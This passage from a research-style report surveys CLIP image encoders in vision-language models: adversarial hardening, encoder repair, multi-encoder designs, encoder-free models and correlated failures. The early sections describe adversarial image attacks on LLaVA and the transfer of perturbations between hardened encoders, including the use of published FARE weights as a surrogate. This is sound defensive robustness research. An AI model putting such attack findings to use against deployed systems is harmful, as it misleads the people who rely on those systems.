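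TeCoA, an earlier method, offers no such guarantee. It trains CLIP to match altered ImageNet photographs with their class names using cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. The lengths can therefore drift during training, and a VLM that uses the vectors without rescaling them then receives unfamiliar input. TeCoA also uses only ImageNet's class names and does nothing to preserve how the encoder represents other subjects.

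Schlarmann and colleagues put both kinds of encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing the connector or language model. They had trained each kind with perturbations of up to 2/255 or 4/255. They then attacked the complete VLM, with full access to it and perturbations of up to 4/255. VQAv2 consists of general questions about photographs, and TextVQA consists of questions that require reading text in them.

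| Encoder (training limit) | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, attacked (%) | TextVQA, clean (%) | TextVQA, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 66.9 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

FARE keeps more of LLaVA's ordinary accuracy than TeCoA and gives similar protection. The version trained at 4/255 lowers LLaVA's accuracy on clean VQAv2 images by 6.2 points and cuts its accuracy at reading text by about a quarter. Reading text may be affected more because letters depend on fine detail, and an encoder trained to ignore small changes may also ignore some of that detail. The hardening takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

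The protection is far from complete. Even with the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA lost more than half of its correct answers on VQAv2 under attack. Targeted attacks are harder, and Schlarmann and colleagues report that encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted the imperceptible ones they tried. In their street example, LLaVA with this FARE encoder described the altered photograph correctly.

### A weakness that hardened encoders share

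An attacker can also compute perturbations against a hardened encoder. Wang and colleagues tested how well these perturbations transfer between versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that differ only in their encoder. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 and three hardened versions of it, namely TeCoA, FARE and SimCLIP, the last two of which need no labels. They tested 500 VQAv2 questions that LLaVA answered correctly with all four encoders. The table shows how often perturbations of up to 4/255 made the answer wrong.

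| Images altered on LLaVA with | CLIP (%) | FARE (%) | TeCoA (%) | SimCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Images altered on plain CLIP almost never worked on the hardened encoders, even though the design, connector and language model were the same. Altered images transferred much more often between hardened encoders. Those altered on FARE fooled the SimCLIP version 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for images altered on SimCLIP itself, so they were about 91% as effective. Images transferred to or from TeCoA were 43% to 51% as effective as images altered on the target itself. FARE and SimCLIP may have more in common because both train without labels, while TeCoA uses class names.

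The low rates are partly due to the attack, which Wang and colleagues kept simple so that transfer wouldn't come from a sophisticated method. It fooled LLaVA with plain CLIP only 35% of the time, while the stronger attack in *Robust CLIP* left that model with no correct answers at the same limit. The table is therefore more useful for comparing encoders than for predicting what a determined attacker could achieve.

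To look for a cause, the researchers recorded which pixels, if changed slightly, would most affect the error, and in which direction. For plain CLIP, these pixels were scattered, and their pattern had almost nothing in common with those of the hardened encoders. The hardened encoders were sensitive mainly to meaningful parts of the picture, and their patterns partly matched one another. This suggests that hardening removes many of the ways to mislead an encoder, and that the remaining ways are similar across hardened encoders.

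Results with a larger perturbation limit of 16/255 fit this explanation. Images altered to fool the hardened encoders also fooled the plain CLIP version 28% to 31% of the time, while images altered to fool plain CLIP still fooled the hardened versions less than 1% of the time. A perturbation that changes meaningful parts of a picture can mislead an ordinary encoder too, although with perturbations this large, some of the errors may come from general damage to the image.

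A developer that keeps its hardened encoder secret may therefore be less protected than it seems, because an attacker can use the published FARE weights as a surrogate. Switching at random between FARE and SimCLIP would also help little, because an image altered on FARE would still succeed about 12.7% of the time, compared with 13.8% if the VLM always used FARE. Hardening still reduces the risk overall, since even the highest transfer rate between hardened encoders, 11.8%, is about a third of the 35.0% that the same attack achieves on plain CLIP.

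It is less clear whether hardening alone creates the shared weakness. Wang and colleagues found some transfer between hardened image classifiers of four different designs, averaging 5.8% with the simplest attack. The average was 2.8% from the ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary classifiers of other designs. But FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP are all retrained versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, so they may also have inherited weaknesses from it.

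*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this common origin matters. It compares hardened encoders inside LLaVA on image captioning and VQAv2. Altered images transferred well among CLIP-based encoders and between two encoders from another hardened family, AdvXL. Transfer between the two groups was limited, even though all the VLMs used the same language model. A hardened encoder from outside the CLIP group may therefore share fewer weaknesses with FARE than another retrained copy of CLIP would.

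## Does repairing, supplementing or removing the CLIP encoder help?

Repairing or supplementing the encoder usually raises scores on questions about visual detail, but only modestly, and vision-language models (VLMs) still answer far fewer of these questions correctly than people do. One of the larger gains came from a method that leaves CLIP unchanged and trains the language model with help from other vision models. VLMs with no separate encoder can learn to read documents nearly as well as recent models that have one, but they need a lot of training. It is unclear whether their mistakes differ from those of VLMs with encoders.

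### Retraining CLIP with an image generator

Some repair methods train CLIP's published weights further, using feedback from an image generator. If the generator can't reproduce a photograph from CLIP's vector, the vector is probably missing information about the photograph. For example, if the vector for a photograph of a dog facing left doesn't record the direction, about half of the generated images will show the dog facing right.

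Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, turn this into a training method. It builds on unCLIP, an OpenAI design in which a generator learns to produce images from CLIP's vectors. During unCLIP's training, the program takes an image $x$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$, with a strength that depends on a step number $t$. The generator $G$ receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step number and the vector $E(x)$ that CLIP's encoder gives the clean image. It estimates the noise, and training reduces the average error

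$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_G(x_t,\,t,\,E(x))\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_G$ is the generator's estimate. The vector helps because knowing what the picture shows makes it easier to tell noise from content. At this stage only the generator learns, and CLIP's encoder stays fixed.

un²CLIP then swaps the roles. It freezes the generator and trains the encoder to reduce the same error. The encoder can do this only by putting more useful information about the image into its vector. In terms of information theory, the goal is to raise

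$$I(x;E(x)) = H(x)-H(x\mid E(x))$$

Here $H(x)$ is the uncertainty about an image before seeing its vector, and $H(x\mid E(x))$ is what remains afterwards. The first term doesn't depend on the encoder, so training can change only the second. The method needs only images, not captions.

Freezing the generator also keeps the vectors usable. The generator works only with vectors like those of the original CLIP, so an encoder that drifts too far from them gets worse results. When the researchers trained the generator too, it reconstructed images slightly better, but the encoder became worse at matching images to descriptions. The encoder scored 27.4% on MMVP-VLM, the test with 135 image pairs, compared with 32.6% with the generator frozen.

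The original encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels, scored 19.3%, so un²CLIP raised the number of correct pairs from 26 to 44. Guessing would average about 34. On orientation, however, the score fell from 2 of 15 pairs to none. The paper includes a reconstructed image in which the new encoder captures an object's orientation correctly, but this evidently doesn't mean that the encoder can match orientation to words.

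### What the retrained encoder changes in LLaVA

un²CLIP trains the vector that CLIP compares with text, while LLaVA uses the patch tokens. The training changes the weights that produce both, and a test of image segmentation suggests that the patch tokens improved too. In this test, a program labels each part of an image by comparing its patch vectors with the names of objects and materials. The score measures how well the labelled areas overlap with the true ones. With the best of four labelling methods, the average over eight datasets rose from 30.8 to 34.3.

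Li and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with the new encoder and LLaVA's usual settings. The table compares un²CLIP with two other methods that use image generators. DIVA uses a text-to-image generator, whose input differs from CLIP's vectors, so it needs an extra trained layer to connect CLIP to the generator. GenHancer trains its own generators. The first row gives the 224-pixel encoder's score alone, and the other rows give the complete VLM's scores.

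| Test | Original CLIP (%) | DIVA (%) | GenHancer (%) | un²CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP-VLM, encoder alone | 19.3 | 25.9 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| MMVP, pairs | 24.7 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Counting and position (CV-Bench 2D, COCO images) | 60.9 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| Depth and distance (CV-Bench 3D) | 58.7 | 60.2 | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| Is the object there? (POPE, hardest part) | 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
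| School science questions with images | 66.8 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 68.4 |

All three repairs helped on the visual tests, so some of the improvement does reach the VLM's answers. But better matching by the encoder doesn't translate directly into better answers. un²CLIP beats DIVA by 6.7 points on MMVP-VLM, yet LLaVA gets the same MMVP score with either. (LLaVA's usual settings call for the 336-pixel encoder, so the comparison with the first row is approximate.)

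The MMVP gain is ten pairs out of 150, about as much as LLaVA-1.5-7B gained from the M3ID decoding method, which changes neither the encoder nor the training. The baseline is also uncertain, since the same model's reported scores range from 20.0% to 28.0% across different groups and evaluations.

Retraining an encoder this way takes little compute. One pass through about 3 million images took 15 to 32 hours on eight A100 processors, or at most 256 processor-hours, while CLIP's original training took an estimated 73,000 processor-hours on slower chips. The method requires a generator that already works with the encoder's vectors. Such generators were publicly available for two CLIP models, but the researchers had to train one for SigLIP. The developer must also retrain the VLM to get the gains in the table.

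### Gains of a few image pairs

The image encoder can also be repaired with less compute by training it further with a contrastive loss. ComCLIP, which Wang and colleagues propose in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, freezes CLIP's text encoder and trains the image encoder for one pass through a small collection of captioned images, without using an image generator.

Earlier attempts to continue CLIP's contrastive training had damaged the model, which other researchers blamed on small batches. ComCLIP's developers trace most of the damage to the scale $t$, which multiplies the similarities in the loss. When they continued training a smaller CLIP model at a scale of about 14, where CLIP's original training started, its average accuracy on 12 image classification tests fell from 61.8% to 57.9%. At a scale of 100, it rose to 62.9%. The higher scale concentrates training on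 the few captions the model still confuses, so it disturbs less of what CLIP has already learned.

ComCLIP adds two more terms to the contrastive loss. One penalizes the squared distance between an image's new vector and its original CLIP vector. The other uses DINOv2 as a guide to which images resemble each other. For each image $i$ in a batch, the program converts its similarities to the batch's images into probabilities, once with DINOv2's vectors ($P^{\text{D}}_{ij}$) and once with CLIP's ($P^{\text{C}}_{ij}$). Training reduces the difference

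$$\sum_j P^{\text{D}}_{ij}\log\frac{P^{\text{D}}_{ij}}{P^{\text{C}}_{ij}}$$

which is zero when both encoders give the same probabilities. CLIP can thus learn DINOv2's view of which images are alike without copying its vectors, which have no link to words.

On MMVP-VLM, ComCLIP with ViT-L/14 averaged 24.2% over three training runs, compared with 19.0% for CLIP-Refine, a rival method trained on the same data. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.025) but amounts to only seven image pairs, at 0.74 points each. Both averages are below the 25% expected from guessing.

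With the smaller model, three ComCLIP runs that differed only in their random starting conditions matched 16, 20 and 24 pairs, so a single run could make the method look either useless or clearly helpful. Averaging over runs reduces this variation but not the uncertainty from the choice of test images. For a score of 24% on 135 pairs, that uncertainty gives a standard error of about 3.7 points.

Wang and colleagues also put ComCLIP into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the connector or language model. Of nine scores on general and visual tests, four improved, two stayed the same and three fell, with an average relative change of 0.02%. ComCLIP can therefore replace the original encoder without harming the VLM's overall performance, but replacement alone doesn't improve its answers. The language model may need to be trained with the improved vectors before it can use them, as it was in the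 un²CLIP experiment.

### Changing the main training

Developers can change an encoder's main training instead of repairing the encoder afterward, as Tschannen and colleagues at Google DeepMind did with SigLIP 2. During training, they added a decoder that the finished encoder doesn't need. The decoder has to locate the regions that captions describe, so the encoder's vectors have to preserve where things are. Matching a whole image with a caption rarely requires this information.

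One of the two image-only tasks near the end of training hides patches and directly trains the patch vectors, which are the vectors a VLM uses.

SigLIP 2 led the comparison of 210 small VLMs, but it is hard to say what the added tasks contributed. Its only available MMVP-VLM score, which may be too low, is no better than the original SigLIP's, so it gives no evidence that the added tasks fixed the failures that MMVP-VLM tests.

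### Combining several encoders

The first mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2 showed that a second encoder can help LLaVA with visual detail. Cambrian-1, a family of VLMs from 2024, extended the idea to four encoders: OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt is a convolutional network rather than a Vision Transformer, and it takes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Like CLIP and SigLIP, it learned by matching images with captions.

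Before designing a new connector, the builders tried simply joining the encoders' vectors for each position end to end. These are some of their results, using the same language model and training data:

| Encoders | Average of 16 tests | MMVP (% of pairs) | Depth and distance (%) | Charts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, DINOv2 | 51.6 | 30.0 | 53.6 | 43.0 |
| SigLIP, ConvNeXt | 54.5 | 32.0 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
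| SigLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 | 54.5 | 34.7 | 60.3 | 48.2 |
| SigLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP | 54.7 | 32.7 | 60.4 | 50.2 |

Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP and ConvNeXt left the average score unchanged. It improved answers about depth and distance and raised the number of correct MMVP pairs by four, but it made answers about charts worse. Adding ConvNeXt to SigLIP raised the average more than adding DINOv2 did, even though ConvNeXt was also trained on captions. This is probably because ConvNeXt takes larger input images, which preserve small print. An extra encoder can therefore help by adding resolution as well as by supplying details that caption training misses.

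Joining vectors in this way requires every encoder to produce a grid of the same size, so the program has to shrink the finer grids and may lose detail. Cambrian-1's connector, the Spatial Vision Aggregator, avoids this. It starts with a grid of learned vectors, called queries, one for each visual token that the language model will receive. A query $q$ gathers information only from its own part of the picture. If that part contains the encoder vectors $1, \dots, N$, drawn from all four encoders, the updated query is

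$$q^* = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e^{q\cdot k_n/\sqrt{C}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{C}}}\;v_n$$

where $k_n$ and $v_n$ are two learned conversions of encoder vector $n$, and $C$ is the length of the query. The fraction is the weight that the query gives to each vector, and the weights sum to 1. An encoder with a finer grid simply contributes more vectors to each sum. The connector repeats this step at intervals inside the language model, so later layers can gather details that the first pass left out.

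With the same four encoders, using the connector instead of joining the vectors raised the average score on charts and text, where resolution matters, from 50.1 to 55.5. It raised the score on vision-centric questions, such as counting and depth, only from 52.6 to 53.2.

Running four encoders adds substantial computation and time. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared a four-encoder design with LLaVA-1.5, using the same 7-billion-parameter language model and 576 image tokens for both. The four-encoder design needed 13.0 trillion arithmetic operations and 193 milliseconds to answer, while LLaVA-1.5 needed 8.55 trillion and 136 milliseconds. Almost all of the added operations came from the encoders, which went from using 0.35 trillion to 4.5 trillion.

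### Learning from other vision models during training

To avoid most of that extra computation, the same group proposes VaCo, which uses other vision models only as teachers while the VLM trains. The four teachers are DINOv2, Depth Anything V2 (which estimates distance from the camera), OneFormer (which outlines and labels objects) and VGGT (which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes). After training, the VLM uses only its usual encoder to answer questions.

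VaCo places a few learned vectors between the image tokens and the question, eight for each teacher. As the language model processes the sequence, these vectors collect information from the image tokens. A small additional network then tries to predict the teacher's output from them. If $\hat f$ is the prediction and $f$ is the teacher's actual output for the image, training reduces

$$\|\hat f-f\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

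in addition to the usual loss on the text of the answer. The second term is a contrastive loss, like CLIP's, that requires the prediction to fit its own image better than the other images in the batch. For the depth teacher, for example, the language model has to extract from CLIP's tokens whatever they reveal about distance. The learned vectors come before the question, so the model can use what they have collected when it answers.

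The four groups of vectors can't exchange information with each other. With all four teachers, the VLM scored 37.9% on MMVP with this restriction and 30.6% without it. With a single teacher, scores ranged from 33.6% for DINOv2 to 36.6% for VGGT.

The table shows the effect on MMVP for two encoders and two language models, all with about 7 billion parameters in the language model.

| Encoder | Language model | Without VaCo (%) | With VaCo (%) |
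|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, 336 pixels | Vicuna-1.5 | 28.0 | 37.9 |
| OpenAI CLIP, 336 pixels | Qwen2 | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | Vicuna-1.5 | 27.3 | 41.2 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | Qwen2 | 40.7 | 52.7 |

These gains are larger than those from un²CLIP, although both encoders stayed frozen. The teachers are not used when the VLM answers, so all its information about the image still comes from the same patch tokens. The gains therefore support the view that many MMVP errors occur because the language model fails to use information that the encoder provides.

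The exact size of the gain is less certain. Wang and colleagues list the MMVP score of LLaVA-1.5-7B without VaCo as 28.0% in one comparison and 20.0% in another. Some scores, such as 37.9%, don't correspond to a whole number of correct pairs out of 150, so they may be averages or reflect a different scoring method. Part of the improvement may come from the training data. VaCo's training made three passes through Cambrian-1's 737,000 examples, which include many charts and documents.

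Scores on other tests also improved, but less consistently. With CLIP and Vicuna, accuracy on everyday photographs (RealWorldQA) rose from 52.7% to 57.6%, and accuracy on documents rose from 33.4% to 42.6%. With SigLIP and Vicuna, the score on documents didn't change. Answering takes 140 milliseconds instead of 136 and requires about 5% more arithmetic. Training needs more computation than these figures suggest, because the teachers also have to process the training images.

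### Encoders trained without captions

A builder can also use a separate encoder that wasn't trained to match images with captions. DINOv2, one such encoder, usually performs worse in VLMs than the CLIP family, but it was trained on fewer images, and fewer of them contained text. To control for this difference, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained self-supervised encoders and CLIP models on the same web images in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. The self-supervised encoders kept improving up to 7 billion parameters and matched CLIP on a wide range of visual questions.

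A useful encoder thus seems easier to train with captions, but possible to train without them. In the smaller matched experiment, with 10 million images, the encoder trained without captions was still 7.5 points behind on reading text. Doing without captions takes a larger encoder, and one with 7 billion parameters is as large as LLaVA's whole language model.

### Removing the encoder

An encoder-free model has no separately pretrained image encoder. It cuts the image into squares and converts each square's pixels directly into a vector for the language model. A square of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 colour values, which a single matrix of learned weights can convert. The language model's layers have to learn to recognise edges, letters and objects.

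Google's Gemma 4 12B works roughly this way. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe how it merges groups of nine small patches, so that each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels. They built encoder-free models with a similar design and compared them with models that use SigLIP 2. The text vectors behaved almost identically in both kinds of model, but the image vectors changed much more in the early layers of the encoder-free models, so those layers had evidently taken over the encoder's work.

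The ability to use visual input can appear suddenly. Early in training, the encoder-free models' loss on text about images fell slowly, then dropped sharply. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention on visual tokens rose from 0.22 to 0.65 during the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop explains this. The model learns only from predicting text, so its visual vectors improve only if it uses them for that prediction. At first the vectors contain little useful information, so the model gives them little attention. Once they become slightly informative, the model attends to them more and they improve faster.

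### Measuring what the encoder contributes

A model can lower its loss on text about images just by learning what such text usually says, without seeing any better. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) therefore measure how much the image itself helps by computing a model's average loss on the same text under three conditions: with the real image ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$), with the image's 32-pixel squares shuffled ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{perm}}$), and with a plain gray image of the same size ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}}$).

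Visual information gain is the increase in loss when the gray image replaces the real one:

$$\text{VIG}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{VIG}_{\text{global}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{perm}},\qquad \text{VIG}_{\text{layout}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{perm}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

Global information, such as colours and textures, is what the model can still use after the image's squares are shuffled. Layout information depends on how the squares fit together. It includes left and right, the order of letters in a word, and the shape of any object larger than one square.

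Gains are measured in nats because the loss uses natural logarithms. A gain of 0.70 nats means that the image's layout makes the correct next token about twice as probable on average, since $e^{0.70}\approx 2.0$. A gain of 0.06 nats means an increase of only about 6%.

The researchers trained a language model with 323 million parameters in two versions, one with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and one that received pixels directly. These are the results after 40 billion tokens, half of them from text alone:

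| Type of image | Layout information, no encoder (nats) | Layout information, SigLIP 2 (nats) | Loss on shuffled images, no encoder | Loss on shuffled images, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with captions | 0.23 | 0.73 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Charts | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| General questions | 0.07 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Documents | 0.06 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Science and mathematics figures | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
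| Screenshots | 0.03 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 1.40 |

On shuffled images, the two versions have nearly the same loss for every image type except charts, where the encoder version does slightly worse. The encoder helps only when the layout is intact, and it helps most on documents and screenshots. This suggests that a caption-trained encoder mainly contributes the ability to read, which is consistent with the encoder comparisons. But SigLIP 2 learned from intact pictures, so part of the near-tie may occur because shuffling makes its vectors less useful, even for details within a single square.

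The total gain is less suitable for comparing the two versions, because a model that relies heavily on images does worse when given a gray one, which increases its measured gain without improving its answers. On documents, for example, the loss with a gray image was 1.75 for the encoder version and 1.62 for the other.

Testing the answers directly led to the same conclusion. When the version with an encoder was given the real image instead of a gray one, its accuracy on digits in answers about documents rose from 62.4% to 89.9%. The same change added 1.7 to 3.4 points for the encoder-free models, which ranged from 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters. Larger models didn't gain more layout information from documents.

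Ge and colleagues also tried substitutes for the pretrained encoder in their smallest model. Nearly doubling the amount of document text per training token left layout information on documents at 0.04 nats. Using smaller squares of 16 by 16 pixels lowered it to 0.01, partly because the model saw fewer images for the same number of tokens. Adding a network with SigLIP 2's architecture but random weights didn't help either. After 8 billion tokens, the model with this network had reached 0.007 nats, compared with 0.018 for the plain encoder-free model and 0.47 with the pretrained encoder. The benefit therefore comes from what SigLIP 2 learned in its own long training, which the 40 billion tokens don't include. A longer run might have let the random network catch up.

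### Larger encoder-free models

Three public families of encoder-free models use layout far better than these small ones. On the same documents, Gemma 4 12B reaches 0.53 to 0.76 nats, depending on the version and settings, and the final versions of NEO and Mono-InternVL reach 0.60 to 0.72. Recent models with an encoder, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, reach 0.65 to 0.82. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a 336-pixel CLIP encoder, reaches only 0.19. So a well-trained model without an encoder can get much more from a document's layout than an older model that depends on CLIP.

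Models without an encoder may still have a small disadvantage. A 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model with an encoder has 0.20 nats more layout information than the encoder-free 12B model when both receive about 260 image tokens. The two models also differ in size and design. But the 12B model also scores below a smaller Gemma 4 model with an encoder on extracting the contents of documents, and size alone can't explain that result.

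Ge and colleagues can't tell which part of the training closes most of the gap. Mono-InternVL rose from 0.27 to 0.72 nats between its first training stage and its final version, but its data and the set of trained weights also changed. NEO and Mono-InternVL start from an already trained language model and train on at least several hundred million image-text examples, compared with 19.8 million in the small experiments.

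### Do encoder-free models catch up?

Chen and colleagues studied this with eleven model sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters. The models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The researchers trained each size on the same data with and without SigLIP 2, an encoder with about 400 million parameters that continued to learn along with the language model. For each amount of computation, they estimated the lowest loss each design could reach with the best balance between model size and training data.

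They then fitted a curve to these losses for each design:

$$\mathcal{L}(C)=E+K\,C^{-\gamma}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however much computation was used, which the researchers assume is the same for both designs. $K$ sets the height of the curve and $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls. On text about images, $\gamma$ is 0.378 without the encoder and 0.300 with it, so the encoder-free models' loss starts higher but falls faster.

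The curves meet where $K_{\text{free}}\,C^{-\gamma_{\text{free}}}$ equals $K_{\text{enc}}\,C^{-\gamma_{\text{enc}}}$, which gives

$$C_{\text{meet}}=\left(\frac{K_{\text{free}}}{K_{\text{enc}}}\right)^{1/(\gamma_{\text{free}}-\gamma_{\text{enc}})}$$

The fitted curves put this point at about $6\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, with an 80% interval from $4.2\times10^{21}$ to $1.0\times10^{22}$. Large developers can easily train at this scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that training Kimi K2.5, a recent large model, took about $10^{25}$ operations.

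The encoder-free models are predicted to catch up, but they hadn't done so when the experiments stopped at $10^{21}$ operations. At that point they needed about 1.6 times as much computation as the encoder models to reach the same loss. The prediction is also sensitive to small errors. The exponent in the formula is about 13, so if the ratio of the two $K$ values were 5% higher, the models would meet at almost twice as much computation. The main comparison counts only the language model's computation, and including the encoder's would favour the encoder-free design and bring the meeting point closer.

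The fitted curves predict that encoder-free models will catch up first on science and mathematics, then on charts, and much later on screenshots, documents and captions. The gaps in layout information that Ge and colleagues measured follow a similar order. Among the five image types both studies cover, their small models had the narrowest gap on science figures, followed by charts. If layout information kept growing at the rate they observed, their encoder-free models would need about 130 billion tokens to match the frozen encoder on charts and more than 900 billion on documents. A sudden improvement like the one Chen and colleagues saw could reduce the number of tokens needed.

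Removing the encoder also increases the computation needed to run the model. For the same loss, the best encoder-free model needs about 25% more computation per token in its language model, which now does the encoder's job as well as its own. Developers often train a smaller model for longer so that it takes less computation to run, and this suits the encoder-free design less well. With five times the usual amount of training data for a given model size, the predicted meeting point rises to $1.2\times10^{22}$ operations.

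### Different mistakes or fewer mistakes?

Scores on individual tests give some idea of where the two designs differ. Chen and colleagues tested six model sizes after about 100 billion training tokens. The table shows the scores at the largest size, 33 billion parameters, and the encoder version's average lead across all six sizes.

| Test | With SigLIP 2 | No encoder | Average lead with encoder, six sizes |
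|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, position, depth (CV-Bench) | 56.2 | 53.8 | 1 |
| Everyday photographs (RealWorldQA) | 42.7 | 39.9 | 3 |
| Scientific diagrams (AI2D) | 57.3 | 53.5 | 4 |
| Is the object there? (POPE) | 71.6 | 61.8 | 9 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 49.9 | 43.8 | 16 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 54.3 | 42.7 | 17 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 68.9 | 57.0 | 19 |

The encoder helps most with reading and hardly at all with counting, position and depth, details that CLIP-family models often miss. This doesn't show that encoder-free models avoid CLIP's particular weaknesses. Guessing would score roughly 40% on CV-Bench, so both designs are poor at it, and we can't infer much about why each one fails from a near-tie between two weak models.

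Average scores can't show whether the two designs fail on the same questions. Ge and colleagues' measure has the same limit because it averages the loss over many tokens. It also can't isolate a detail such as which way a dog faces, because it groups reading, object shapes and position together as layout.

Encoder-free models may make some of the same mistakes. An encoder-free model still learns to see by predicting text, so training does little to teach it details that the text rarely mentions. Its training can include questions about such details, unlike caption matching, but so can the training of a VLM with an encoder. Some encoder-free models, including EVE, HoVLE and VoRA, are also trained to match a pretrained encoder's vectors, so they may pick up that encoder's blind spots even though the finished model doesn't contain it.

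Researchers could test this by training the same language model on the same data with a CLIP-family encoder, a self-supervised encoder and no encoder, until all three versions had similar overall accuracy, and then comparing their errors question by question. They would need test images that weren't chosen from CLIP's known failures, which rules out MMVP.

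## What does a shared encoder mean for the reliability of many models at once?

If many vision-language models (VLMs) use the same image encoder, a fault in it can make them all fail on the same images. Using several models together then gives less protection against errors than it would if they failed independently. VLMs do tend to get the same questions wrong, but no published study seems to separate the encoder's contribution from that of the language models and training data, which VLMs often share too.

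### Three models with one shared fault

Failures are correlated when several models fail on the same input more often than their separate error rates would predict. Suppose three VLMs each answer wrongly on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of images.

Now suppose that all three use an encoder with a fault that makes them fail together on 3% of images. Each model's remaining errors, on 7% of all images, fall independently among the other 97%. The share of images on which all three fail is then

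$$0.03+0.97\times\left(\frac{0.07}{0.97}\right)^3\approx 0.0304$$

or about 3.04%, some thirty times as often. Each model still errs on 10% of images, so its own accuracy score doesn't reveal the change.

If the questions have two possible answers, a majority vote of the three models would be wrong on 2.8% of images with independent errors and on 4.4% with the shared fault. Adding voters reduces only the independent errors. Fifteen such models would outvote nearly all of these, but they would still fail together on the 3% of images affected by the shared fault. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining problem solvers, shows more generally that if a shared cause can push a whole committee below chance, no number of extra voters removes the resulting errors.

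A common way to express the loss is the effective number of models,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the actual number and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' failures. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.28, so the three models are worth about 1.9 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.28, or about 3.6. The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from image to image, so it is a guide to redundancy rather than a literal count.

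### From hiring to images

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

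Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than two firms' own evaluators and that each firm does better by using, whatever the other does. Yet if both firms use it, they hire weaker candidates on average than if both had kept their own evaluators. This happens because the second firm to hire has to take the next name on the same list, while an independent ranking would have given it a fresh judgement of the remaining candidates.

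This result applies to images only by analogy. The loss in the model arises because two firms compete for the same candidates, whereas two people who ask VLMs about a photograph don't compete for the answer. In both cases, though, a shared tool can be the best choice for each user separately and still make users more likely to fail together. Even for hiring, researchers dispute the size of the harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its own model of a hiring market, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere.

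That second harm is the subject of work by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*. An applicant whom every employer's software rejects has nowhere else to apply, however accurate each program is on average. To measure this, the researchers divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected from the systems' separate failure rates:

$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all systems fail the same person})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails})\times\dots\times\Pr(\text{system }k\text{ fails})}$$

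Independent failures give $H = 1$, and the three VLMs with the shared fault give about 30.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to have a higher $H$, and in tables of credit and census data they usually did. Models trained on the same examples made errors on the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although the two groups had almost identical error rates.

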